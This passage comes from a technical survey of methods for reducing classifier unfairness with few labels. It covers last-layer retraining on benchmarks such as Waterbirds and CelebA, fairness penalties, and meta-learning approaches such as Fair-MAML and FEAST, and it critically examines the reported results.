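The second term, ℓ1 regularization, pushes many weights to exactly zero. This matters because the weights can outnumber the examples. On Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird pictures, the fit has about 500 images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. To choose τ, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted on half of the held-out data, compared worst-group accuracies on the other half, and then refitted on all the held-out data.

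Averaging over draws also helps, especially on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 85% with one draw to 88.6% with three. But it can use many more labels than the size of one draw suggests. CelebA's validation split contains 182 blond men, so each draw has 728 images, 182 from each of the four groups. Every draw includes the same blond men but resamples the other three groups, so ten draws can use up to 5,642 different images.

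The images also have to be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they used new images. On Waterbirds, they found that the network's features for minority images it had trained on differed from its features for new minority images. A firm that knows the sex of fifty people should therefore check whether they were in its training set.

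### Results on four benchmarks

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column shows Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Task | Worst group, base model | Worst group, refitted | Overall, base model | Overall, refitted | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
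| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 69.9 |

The refit roughly matches group DRO with far fewer group labels, although it falls three points short on MultiNLI. Only the CelebA task compares how a classifier treats people who differ in a sensitive attribute. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the background behind a bird. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the attribute is the presence of words such as "never". In CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, the attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims, regardless of who wrote it.

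The four-point fall in overall accuracy adds far more mistakes than the improvement on blond men removes. CelebA's test set has 19,962 photographs, 180 of them of blond men, so the fall means about 800 more mistakes in total, while the rise from 46.9% to 88.3% means about 75 more blond men classified correctly. Overall accuracy falls because sex is a useful clue on average, and the refit model no longer uses it. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

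*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gain to the better group balance of the held-out set.

### Whether the features are there

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the premise by removing the backgrounds from Waterbirds. They trained a network on images in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network had thus learned to recognise birds almost as well as the second, but a misleading background often led it to the wrong answer.

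They also left the minority groups out of training. A CelebA network trained without blond men had a worst-group accuracy of 21.7%. Refitting its last layer on balanced data that included blond men raised this to 89.0%.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) provides further support by refitting the last layers of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Refitting the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all the paper's tasks, training for group robustness improved the refitted result by at most one or two percentage points. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from better last-layer weights.

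However, many of these features came from pretraining, not from the task. Researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, the refit reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has about 4,800 training images. Izmailov and colleagues used a larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, and reached 94% by training only the last layer on Waterbirds. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of feature learning. CelebA is a more convincing test, because a network trained on it from random weights still reached 85.0% after a refit.

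### Adding a fairness penalty

Deep feature reweighting relies on balanced data alone. Mao and colleagues added a fairness penalty to the refit and tried three objectives. The one for equalized odds is

L_w + α(FP + FN)

where L_w is a weighted cross-entropy and α sets the strength of the penalty. FP is the absolute difference between the sexes in the predicted probability of blond hair, summed over dark-haired people and divided by everyone of that sex. FN does the same with the predicted probability of dark hair, summed over blond people. The accuracy-equality objective is L_w + α|L₁ − L₀|, where L₁ and L₀ are the cross-entropies for the two sexes. The max-min objective drops the average loss and minimises the largest of the four groups' cross-entropies.

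Unlike the squared penalty in the previous section, these absolute values have the same slope at any nonzero gap. If closing each unit of the gap raises cross-entropy by c, then any α above c closes the gap completely on the available data. This is useful, but with few labels, part of that gap may be due to chance.

The divisor in FP and FN also distorts the penalty on unbalanced data. On a group-balanced set, half of each sex is blond, so the terms are half the gaps in average scores. On CelebA's unbalanced validation split, about 2% of men and 25% of women are blond. If the model gave blond people of both sexes an average probability of 0.2 for dark hair, the true gap would be zero, but FN would be about 0.05. The printed penalty would then push the model towards more mistakes on blond men. The penalised refit on unbalanced data nevertheless narrowed the gap, so the code may differ from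 the formula.

Mao and colleagues compared five methods on CelebA with a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over twenty random seeds. The gap in the table is the larger of the two equalized odds gaps. The worst-group figures for the penalised methods come from separate fits with the max-min objective, and the other figures come from fits for equalized odds.

| Layers and data | Penalty | Test accuracy | Gap, training data | Gap, test data | Worst-group accuracy, test |
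|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, training set | Yes | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.393 |
| Last layer, unbalanced set | No | 0.913 | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.598 |
| Last layer, balanced set | No | 0.908 | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.732 |
| Last layer, unbalanced set | Yes | 0.901 | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.717 |
| Last layer, balanced set | Yes | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.803 |

The first row is an example of fairness overfitting, the problem the paper addresses. Comparing the third and last rows separates the effect of the penalty from that of balanced data. Balanced data alone left a gap of 0.207, and adding the penalty halved it but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. For accuracy equality, the penalty on balanced data cut the gap from 0.020 to 0.003, and accuracy fell by less than a point.

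On UTKFace, where the task was to predict whether someone is over 35 and the sensitive attribute was sex, adding the penalty reduced the gap more than balancing the data did. The gap was 0.152 after an ordinary refit, 0.104 with balanced data, and 0.026 with balanced data and the penalty. Accuracy was 0.793, 0.797 and 0.781, respectively.

Neither experiment tests retraining with few labels, since the balanced set has 6,276 images for CelebA and 9,908 for UTKFace. The CelebA set has 1,569 images from each group, including every image of a blond man in the training and validation splits. Nearly nine in ten of those images of blond men had already been used to train the base model. Given what Kirichenko and colleagues found about reusing training images, this may be one reason the gap grew from 0.031 to 0.107 on new people.

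*A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025) also applies the method, in its case to organisations that cannot pool their data. They train a shared model together, then each organisation freezes all but the last layer of its copy and fine-tunes that layer on its own data, with its own choice of fairness measure. The frozen layers keep what the model learned from the other organisations. This would suit a client that is not allowed to pass sensitive labels to a vendor.

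### The hair-only test

Mao and colleagues used far fewer labels to test whether a network trained on unbalanced photographs learns hair colour at all. In 29,300 CelebA training photographs, they kept only the hair and replaced everything else, including the face, with plain grey. They refitted the last layer of the ResNet-18 on 428 of these pictures, 107 from each group, and tested it on the other 28,872. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained on a balanced sample.

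| Data for the base model | Test pictures | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Original photographs, no refit | 0.268 | 0.946 |
| Unbalanced | Hair only, after refit | 0.863 | 0.878 |
| Balanced | Original photographs, no refit | 0.789 | 0.835 |
| Balanced | Hair only, after refit | 0.827 | 0.843 |

Both the pictures and the last layer changed between the 0.268 and 0.863 results, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone. Mao and colleagues were testing whether the features contain information about hair colour, which requires pictures with few other clues to the answer. Even the old last layer might have done much better on such pictures. On Waterbirds, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy by twenty points without retraining the last layer.

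Measuring the repair would require the refitted network's accuracy on the original test photographs. The closest figure is the 0.732 in the earlier table, from a refit on 6,276 balanced photographs, or 0.803 with the max-min objective. Both are well above 0.268 and well below 0.863.

The hair-only test shows that 428 labelled pictures are enough to find weights that separate blond from dark hair in both sexes. The unbalanced base model did slightly better than the balanced one, so the shortage of blond men had not stopped it from learning about hair. However, the pictures came from training photographs, so the network had already seen the same hair with its label. Hair length may also still reveal a person's sex.

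### Worst-group accuracy and the fairness gap

A refit can raise worst-group accuracy while widening the fairness gap. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied deep feature reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases did, so a network could learn that a patch means a benign lesion. Le and colleagues added patches to some malignant images to create the missing group. The held-out set had 60 images from each of the four groups, making this one of the smaller refits in the literature.

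| Group | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under the base model. After retraining, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by about 13 points.

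If the patch is treated as a sensitive attribute, the gap in true positive rates with and without a patch grew from 0.6 to 12.8 points after the refit, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 5.7 to 18 points. Equalized odds therefore worsened on both measures, even though worst-group accuracy improved. Part of this may be due to the added patches, which may not look quite like real ones. But nothing in the method prevents it, because a balanced refit reduces average error over the groups and contains no term that compares them.

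The objective of a last-layer refit is even further from demographic parity. In CelebA's test set, 2.3% of the men and 20.2% of the women are blond, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have a parity gap of about 18 points.

A small gap also doesn't mean the features are good. Mao and colleagues repeated their refit on features from a network trained only on ImageNet, not on CelebA. These weaker features gave a smaller equalized odds gap (0.062, compared with the 0.107 above) but lower accuracy (0.841, compared with 0.892).

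One way to target parity directly is to remove features instead of reweighting them. *FairSplit* (2026) masks some of a network's features. It was tested on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, where the task was to predict whether someone is at least 30, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The mask kept 552 of 768 features and cut the parity gap from 23.0 to 9.5 points. The classifier kept 97% of its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks people. *FairSplit* trained the network end to end rather than repairing a frozen model.

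In another experiment, closer to the frozen setting, *FairSplit* left three large pretrained networks unchanged and trained a few extra layers on top to recognise high cheekbones in CelebA. A new linear layer then used their features to predict whether someone looks young. Every fairness measure improved on this second task, and average precision stayed at 95% or more of its ordinary level. A correction to the features can therefore carry over to a related task, unlike a new set of final weights.

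### Features that new weights cannot fix

The four invented people in the previous section had a core feature and a proxy, each equal to 1 or −1. If both features reach the last layer separately, a refit can ignore the proxy. If the network instead passes on only one number, core + 2 × proxy, the positive class scores 3 and −1 and the negative class scores 1 and −3, so no threshold separates them. With core + ½ × proxy, the positive class scores 1.5 and 0.5 and the negative class scores −0.5 and −1.5, so a threshold of zero works. A refit can therefore still work after some mixing, but it fails if the proxy has more weight than the core feature.

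Le and colleagues looked for mixing of this kind in the skin network. The refit set 96% of the final weights to zero, and some of the features it dropped responded only to patches. Of the features it kept, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from heat maps of a few example features, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may not be accurate.

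Retraining the last layer works worst when the network has never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other, and made the vehicle the true label. A refit could recover the vehicle almost perfectly when the digit matched it in 95% or 99% of training images, but not reliably when the digit matched it in all of them.

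The result was milder on coloured digits. When colour matched class perfectly in training, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. At a 95% match, the refit reached 91.6%.

Training the whole network can also reduce a bias much more than refitting the last layer does. ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by refitting its last layer on pictures without the usual textures. A network trained from scratch on those pictures reached 81%.

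Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out when mixing becomes harmful. In their model, the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance η²_core, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance η²_spu. The best predictor on the training data puts a share

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

of its weight on the core signal and the rest on the spurious feature. If the variances are 1 and 4, α is 0.8. If they are 4 and 1, it is 0.2. Now suppose the network has merged both into one feature in these proportions. To restore the core signal to full strength, the refit must multiply the feature by 1/α. With α = 0.8, this leaves a spurious part of 0.25. With α = 0.2, it leaves a spurious part of 4, which is now pure noise.

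Ye and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, retraining the last layer gives an error at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible, provided that the core noise (η_core) is smaller than the spurious noise (η_spu) and training runs long enough. If the core noise is larger, the error can be many times the minimum.

They tested this by flipping labels. With clean labels, training on Waterbirds gave features that were 1.8 points better after a refit than those of the pretrained network, measured by worst-group accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the trained features were 5.5 points worse. On CelebA the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. Their remedy is to freeze a compressed copy of the pretrained features before training and let the network learn the rest. With 10% flipped labels on Waterbirds, this gave 92.4% instead of 87.6%. (These figures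 compare two groups, defined by the background alone, so they are not comparable with the benchmark table.)

This result matters outside image recognition. Hair colour is easy to label, but whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck. Refitting the bank's model could fail if a proxy for sex correlates more closely with repayment than the applicants' finances do.

Even when the core and spurious features are separate, the refit may rely on the spurious ones. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) considers a logistic regression that penalises the sum of squared weights. A feature that varies more needs a smaller weight to have the same influence on the prediction, so it incurs a smaller penalty. If a direction in feature space has variance λ, giving it an influence of v adds v²/λ to the penalty. For the same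 influence, a spurious direction with variance 25 therefore adds 1/25 as much to the penalty as a core direction with variance 1.

Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. Step 3 of deep feature reweighting equalises the variance of each feature but leaves the correlations. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of whitening in a simulated example, where the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time. By this formula, the core feature has about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one when there are many samples and even more noise features.

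They also found that whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks and could strengthen deep feature reweighting. Whitening needs no attribute labels, so a firm with fifty labelled people could estimate the variances from all its other images. It needs many images, though, because it greatly inflates directions with almost no variance. Holstege and colleagues limit this by using a corrected estimate of the variances.

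Balancing by one attribute also does nothing for an attribute nobody labelled, so a bank that balances its adaptation set by sex should not expect any improvement by race. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) built images with two spurious attributes and gave the methods labels for only one. Methods that used those labels more heavily did worse at removing reliance on both attributes. Their own refit uses no group labels. It combines the images in each class on which the base model has the highest and lowest losses, assuming that minority images mostly have high losses.

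### Which layer to change

Whether the last layer is the best one to tune depends on how the new data differ from the training data. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned one block of layers at a time and froze the others. The first block worked best when the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, even with a single labelled image per class. A middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object. The last layer worked best for Waterbirds and CelebA, where the images stay the same and only the link between attribute and label changes.

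On satellite photographs, retraining the last three blocks raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, compared with 36.9% for retraining the last layer alone and 38.9% for the whole network. By this reasoning, the right layer to retrain depends on why a classifier is unfair. New final weights may be enough if it relies on make-up to recognise blond hair, but if a camera records dark skin poorly, the problem starts in the early layers.

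However, Mao and colleagues repeated the exercise on CelebA with fairness penalties and got a different answer.

| Part tuned | Accuracy, equalized odds fit | Equalized odds gap | Worst-group accuracy, max-min fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.916 | 0.182 | 0.423 |
| Block 1 | 0.903 | 0.071 | 0.860 |
| Block 2 | 0.896 | 0.081 | 0.833 |
| Block 3 | 0.883 | 0.084 | 0.812 |
| Block 4 | 0.883 | 0.135 | 0.770 |
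| Last layer | 0.863 | 0.109 | 0.781 |

Retraining block 1, near the start of the network, gave better results than retraining the last layer on all three measures. This weakens the claim that the unfairness comes only from the final weights. But these fits used the balanced set of thousands of samples. Early layers may not be the better choice with few labels, because a block of convolutional layers has many more weights to overfit.

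Other comparisons favour the last layer. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes a method that finds and changes the weights linked to unfair decisions. In one of its two settings, repairing the last layer left less unfairness on CelebA and UTKFace, by most measures, than repairing an intermediate layer.

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of the network from scratch on balanced validation data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% when they retrained the last layer, 83.0% for the last block and 77.8% for the whole network. Retraining the whole network on Waterbirds gave only 35.6%. Retraining from scratch discards what the base model learned, so these results are not a fair test of the fine-tuning described in the previous section. They also fine-tuned a whole pretrained network on the same data and got 84.4% on CelebA, but that network had no earlier training on CelebA either.

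### A check on frozen features

Izmailov and colleagues use the refit to measure how good a network's features are, and a developer can do the same before relying on the refit. The check needs held-out people with known attributes and true labels. The developer splits each group into five parts, fits the balanced logistic regression on four of them, and predicts the classes of the people in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives everyone a prediction from a fit that excluded them. Each time, the developer chooses the penalty τ using only the four fitting parts. The developer then compares these predictions with the base model's for the same people. If the original pretrained network is available, the developer can repeat the check with its features.

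| Result for the worst group | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Refit much better than the base model | Good features, bad weights | Refit the last layer |
| Refit no better, both accurate | Weights already suitable | Leave the last layer alone |
| Refit no better, both inaccurate | Core features missing or mixed with the proxy | Tune earlier layers |
| Pretrained features better than trained ones | Noisy labels favoured the proxy | Add the pretrained features |
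| Refit better, but the fairness gap is wider | Balance helped the groups unequally | Add a fairness penalty |

The case in the second row can occur in practice. Izmailov and colleagues trained 40 networks to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where most positive images show a drain that doctors inserted as treatment. Refitting the last layer often failed to improve the networks, and they suggest that the networks already weighted their features correctly.

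The check is imprecise with few labels. If fifty people are split evenly into four groups, each group has about twelve, and an accuracy of 85% measured on twelve people has a standard error of ten percentage points. Only a large difference between the refit and the base model would be good evidence of a real change.

A developer who can remove the suspected clue from the images can run the unchanged base model on the altered images to get some evidence of whether it has learned the core features, without any attribute labels. High accuracy would suggest that it has, as with the birds on grey. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a network may also fail on images unlike those it was trained on.

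## Preparing a model in advance to adapt from a few examples

Last-layer retraining can only use the features the base model already has. Researchers in meta-learning doubt that five or ten examples can correct an unprepared model, so they first train it on many related tasks, with only a few examples from each, to find weights from which a short adaptation works well. The model then has much less to learn from the few labels in the new task.

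### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Most of the fairness work builds on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. A task is a prediction problem with its own data, such as predicting loan repayment in one state. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. For each task i, draw K examples and take a gradient step from the shared weights θ, which gives θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).
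3. Draw fresh examples from the same task and compute the loss of θ′ᵢ on them.
4. Change the shared weights to reduce the sum of these losses: θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ).

Step 2 is the inner step and step 4 is the outer update. The outer gradient is with respect to θ, not θ′ᵢ, so it passes through the inner step and involves second derivatives. The fresh examples penalise weights from which the inner step only memorises the K examples. After training, a user with K examples from a new task only has to run the inner step.

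An invented example with two tasks and a single weight θ shows how this differs from ordinary pre-training. Task A has the loss ½θ², task B has the loss (θ − 1)², and the inner step size α is 0.4. Ordinary pre-training minimises the sum of the two losses at θ, while MAML minimises their sum after θ has been updated separately for each task with one gradient step.

| Training | Shared weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
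|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.084 |
| MAML | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.033 |

One inner step covers 80% of the distance to task B's best weight but only 40% of the distance to task A's. MAML therefore starts near task A's best weight and relies on the inner step to move towards task B's. Its loss is twice as high before adaptation but less than half as high afterwards, so a meta-trained model can look poor until someone adapts it.

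### K-shot fairness and Fair-MAML

Slack and colleagues adapted MAML to K-shot fairness, in which a user must also be able to choose different balances between fairness and accuracy with the same K examples. Their method, Fair-MAML, adds a fairness penalty R with weight γ to the loss L, and uses L + γR in both the inner step and the outer update. Including the penalty in the outer update is a sensible precaution against fairness overfitting, because that update uses examples that the inner step did not.

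They offer two penalties:

- For demographic parity, R = 1 − (mean score of the protected group).
- For equal opportunity, R = 1 − (mean score of protected people who truly belong to the positive class).

Neither formula includes the other group, so neither measures a gap. If we use the bank's acceptance rates in place of mean scores, the women's rate of 0.30 gives a parity penalty of 0.70. Raising it to the men's rate of 0.62 closes the gap, but the penalty is then 0.38, and minimising it still pushes the women's rate up. Only the cross-entropy and a suitable choice of γ keep the model from accepting women at a higher rate than men.

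Slack and colleagues chose this because they wanted to raise the protected group's rate without lowering anyone else's. But the model uses the same weights for both groups, so a gradient step that raises women's scores by making the model more lenient in general also raises men's, and the gap may not change.

Adding the equal opportunity penalty is also much like giving extra weight to protected people in the positive class. For such a person with score s, cross-entropy pushes the model's raw output up with strength 1 − s, and the penalty pushes it up with strength s(1 − s).

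One-sided penalties are useful when there are few samples because they work even if the adaptation set contains nobody from the other group. They are also quick to compute. Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019) wanted this in *Fair Meta-Learning*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, because MAML's second derivatives already require a lot of computation.

### Five points from one group

Slack and colleagues first tested Fair-MAML on synthetic two-dimensional points drawn from two overlapping clusters. In each of 100 training tasks, the points above a different straight line through the origin were positive. In the new task, the class depended on which cluster a point came from, so no straight line could separate the classes cleanly. The adaptation set had five points, all positive and all from the protected group, and the model took one gradient step.

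These five points don't show whom to reject. Both the cross-entropy and the penalty push every score upwards, so any sensible boundary has to come mostly from the earlier training. Fair-MAML found a reasonable boundary, while a network pre-trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way usually did not.

The evidence consists of pictures of decision boundaries for a few random draws, with no average accuracy or fairness. The new task was also more like the training tasks than Slack and colleagues suggest. They write that no positive point could lie below the horizontal axis during training, but (−1, −1) lies above a line of slope 5 through the origin, so it would have been positive.

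### Crime rates in thirty states

The second experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, with each US state as a task. The model predicted whether a community's violent crime rate was in the top half for its state. A community counted as protected if African Americans were its largest or second-largest racial group. Slack and colleagues kept the 30 states with at least 20 communities, trained on 25 and held out five. For each held-out state, they updated the model with one gradient step on 10 communities and tested it on the rest, which could be as few as 10 in the smallest states.

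The main baseline was a network of the same size, trained on the same states with the same fairness penalty but without the inner and outer steps. Slack and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same 10 communities and reported the best result from four learning rates. Averaged over three runs, Fair-MAML gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than this baseline over a range of γ. The comparison shows a benefit from meta-learning over fair pre-training, but it does not test a base model trained for accuracy alone.

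LAFTR, the adversarial transfer method, needed at least 30 communities. It also made 100 passes over them, which Slack and colleagues attribute to training its final classifier from scratch in each new state. With 50 communities, Fair-MAML did better on parity and LAFTR did better on equal opportunity.

Fair-MAML's results were not especially fair in absolute terms. In a run on a single held-out state, which Slack and colleagues used to test their Fairness Warnings, the parity version had 69% accuracy and a ratio of positive rates of 87%. The equal opportunity version had 64% accuracy and a ratio of true positive rates of 63%. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

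They also report no results for the meta-trained model without adaptation. That model had learned from 25 other states and may already have been reasonably good in a new one, so we can't tell how much the 10 labelled communities contributed.

### A constraint in the inner step

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification*, put a two-sided constraint in MAML's inner step. They limit the covariance between the sensitive attribute a and a person's distance d from the decision boundary:

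|(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā) dᵢ| ≤ c

where ā is the average of a, and c is a small tolerance. Unlike the one-sided penalties, this measures a difference between the groups. It is zero when both groups have the same average distance. The outer update minimises only the prediction loss, so the constraint affects the shared weights only through the inner step.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 kinds of object. Neither set has a sensitive attribute, so they randomly assigned one to each image, with a probability that depended on the image's class. The experiment tests whether a model can lower a chosen statistic in a few steps, but not whether it can treat people more equally.

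With five classes and one example of each, the covariance on Omniglot fell from 0.39 to 0.18 and accuracy fell from 98.1% to 89.4%. On mini-ImageNet, the covariance fell from 0.91 to 0.61 and accuracy from 44.2% to 35.5%, where random guessing would give 20%. Adding the constraint to matching networks, which classify an image by its similarity to the labelled examples, reduced accuracy less on Omniglot, from 98.0% to 96.5%, while the covariance fell from 0.45 to 0.14.

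Two details weaken these results. Zhao and colleagues gave the random attribute to the unconstrained models as an input but withheld it from the constrained ones, which may explain some of the improvement. Also, when there are several classes, they define d as the model's highest class probability. The covariance between a yes-or-no attribute and a number from 0 to 1 can't exceed 0.25, but most of the unconstrained models have higher values, so the code must have used some other distance.

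### Borrowing people from earlier tasks

*Fair Few-shot Learning with Auxiliary Sets* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a handful of samples cannot support a fairness correction, however well prepared the weights are. A fairness penalty has to estimate a difference between groups, and a set of ten people may contain only one or two from the minority group, or none. The paper's method, FEAST, therefore adds an auxiliary set of people from an earlier task.

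The difficulty is choosing which people to add, because a set from a very different task could push the model in the wrong direction. During meta-training, FEAST keeps a queue of recent adaptation sets. With each set A it stores a key k(A), which is the gradient of the loss and fairness penalty on that set, and so records the direction in which the set moves the weights. For a new task with adaptation set S, a second network g predicts the corresponding direction, and FEAST picks the stored set with the nearest key:

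A* = argmin over A of ‖g(S) − k(A)‖

The model then takes its gradient steps on

L(S) + γ[L(A*) + M]

where L is now the cross-entropy plus the fairness penalty. M is a term that links the two sets. It compares only people with the same sensitive attribute, and it draws the features of a new person towards those of auxiliary people whose class the model considers likely for that person.

Wang and colleagues introduce g because the gradient on a small, unbalanced set does not reliably point in the right direction. However, they train g to reproduce that same gradient. Training over many tasks can average out some of the noise, but if the small sets are all unbalanced in the same way, g will also learn the resulting distortion.

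They divided three data sets into tasks: Adult by country, with sex as the sensitive attribute; Communities and Crime by state, with race; and the Portuguese bank's marketing records by date, with marital status. They trained on 22, 30 and 40 of these tasks, respectively, and tested on six, eight and five. "5-shot" means five examples per class, or ten people. The table gives the 5-shot gaps in mean scores. The equalized odds figure is the sum of two gaps, so it can be as high as 2.

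| Method | Adult, parity | Adult, odds | Crime, parity | Crime, odds | Bank, parity | Bank, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.473 | 0.706 | 0.558 | 0.952 | 0.214 | 0.573 |
| MAML without the attribute as input | 0.447 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.732 | 0.214 | 0.544 |
| Ordinary pre-training with a fairness constraint | 0.365 | 0.513 | 0.390 | 0.692 | 0.248 | 0.659 |
| Fair-MAML, parity penalty | 0.313 | 0.502 | 0.385 | 0.722 | 0.238 | 0.614 |
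| FEAST | 0.258 | 0.355 | 0.203 | 0.309 | 0.190 | 0.524 |

FEAST has the smallest gaps in every column, and its accuracy is within about two percentage points of plain MAML's. Its advantage is largest on the crime data, where each state has few communities. With ten examples per class, its gaps on this data fell further, to 0.164 and 0.217. The gaps widened when Wang and colleagues chose the auxiliary set at random or dropped the linking term. Enlarging the auxiliary set helped only up to a point.

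The other rows are less encouraging for meta-learning. On the crime data, Fair-MAML was hardly better on parity than ordinary fair pre-training and slightly worse on equalized odds, although Slack and colleagues had found a clear advantage for Fair-MAML on that data. Removing race from plain MAML's inputs narrowed the parity gap more than Fair-MAML's penalty did. On the bank data, Fair-MAML had wider gaps than MAML with no fairness penalty.

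### The same methods on stressed speakers

*Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (Shelke, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on recordings of people giving a stressful speech, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The three data sets have 128, 53 and 101 people. The paper also proposes a method, FairM2S, which adds an equalized odds penalty to the inner step and changes the outer update.

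FairM2S removes from each outer update the component along g₀ − g₁, where g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the prediction loss for the two genders. To a first approximation, the remaining update changes both groups' losses by the same amount, so it leaves the gap between them unchanged. Any reduction in the gap must therefore come from elsewhere, mainly the penalty in the inner step.

The table gives the gap in true positive rates on the largest data set, by the number of examples per class.

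| Method | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.204 |
| Fair-MAML | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.223 |
| Zhao and colleagues' constraint | 0.190 | 0.133 | 0.314 |
| FEAST | 0.090 | 0.157 | 0.152 |
| FairM2S | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.012 |

Shelke and colleagues conclude that FairM2S is consistently fairer and more accurate than the other methods. The 0.429 in the middle column contradicts the claim that it is consistently fairer, and that figure has a standard deviation of 0.337 over repeated runs. Most of the other figures also have standard deviations close to their own size, so few of the individual differences are meaningful.

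Fair-MAML had a wider true positive gap than plain MAML in all nine combinations of data set and number of examples, while FEAST had a narrower gap than plain MAML in eight of the nine. These results are not independent, because they share data, but they agree with the bank figures above. Perhaps a penalty that only pushes one group's scores upwards is too crude when that group has two or three members in the adaptation set.

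Plain MAML and Fair-MAML were also poor classifiers. In the data set of 53 people, 70% counted as stressed, so calling everyone stressed would be right about 70% of the time and have no fairness gap. Plain MAML was right 66% of the time and Fair-MAML 64% to 69%. FairM2S did better, at 75% to 78%.

### Whether the preparation has to be meta-learning

Some kind of earlier training clearly helps, since ten people are too few to train a useful classifier from random weights. It is much less certain that this training has to be meta-learning. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared MAML with ordinary pre-training, using the same networks and optimiser and training both to convergence. Pre-training gave higher average accuracy when the tasks were similar, and MAML did when they were diverse. The differences were small, averaging less than a fifth of a standard deviation.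 Tasks made by dividing one census or one bank's records are probably fairly similar, which would explain why fair pre-training came so close to Fair-MAML in Wang and colleagues' results.

The tests may also exaggerate how well any preparation works. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) compared pre-training on other classes from the same data set with pre-training on a different data set, using eight image data sets and three few-shot methods. Pre-training on the same data set raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points over no pre-training, while pre-training on a different one raised it by 23.75. On Omniglot, with five classes and one example of each, accuracy was 62.3% after pre-training on other Omniglot characters and averaged 43.4% after pre-training on other data sets.

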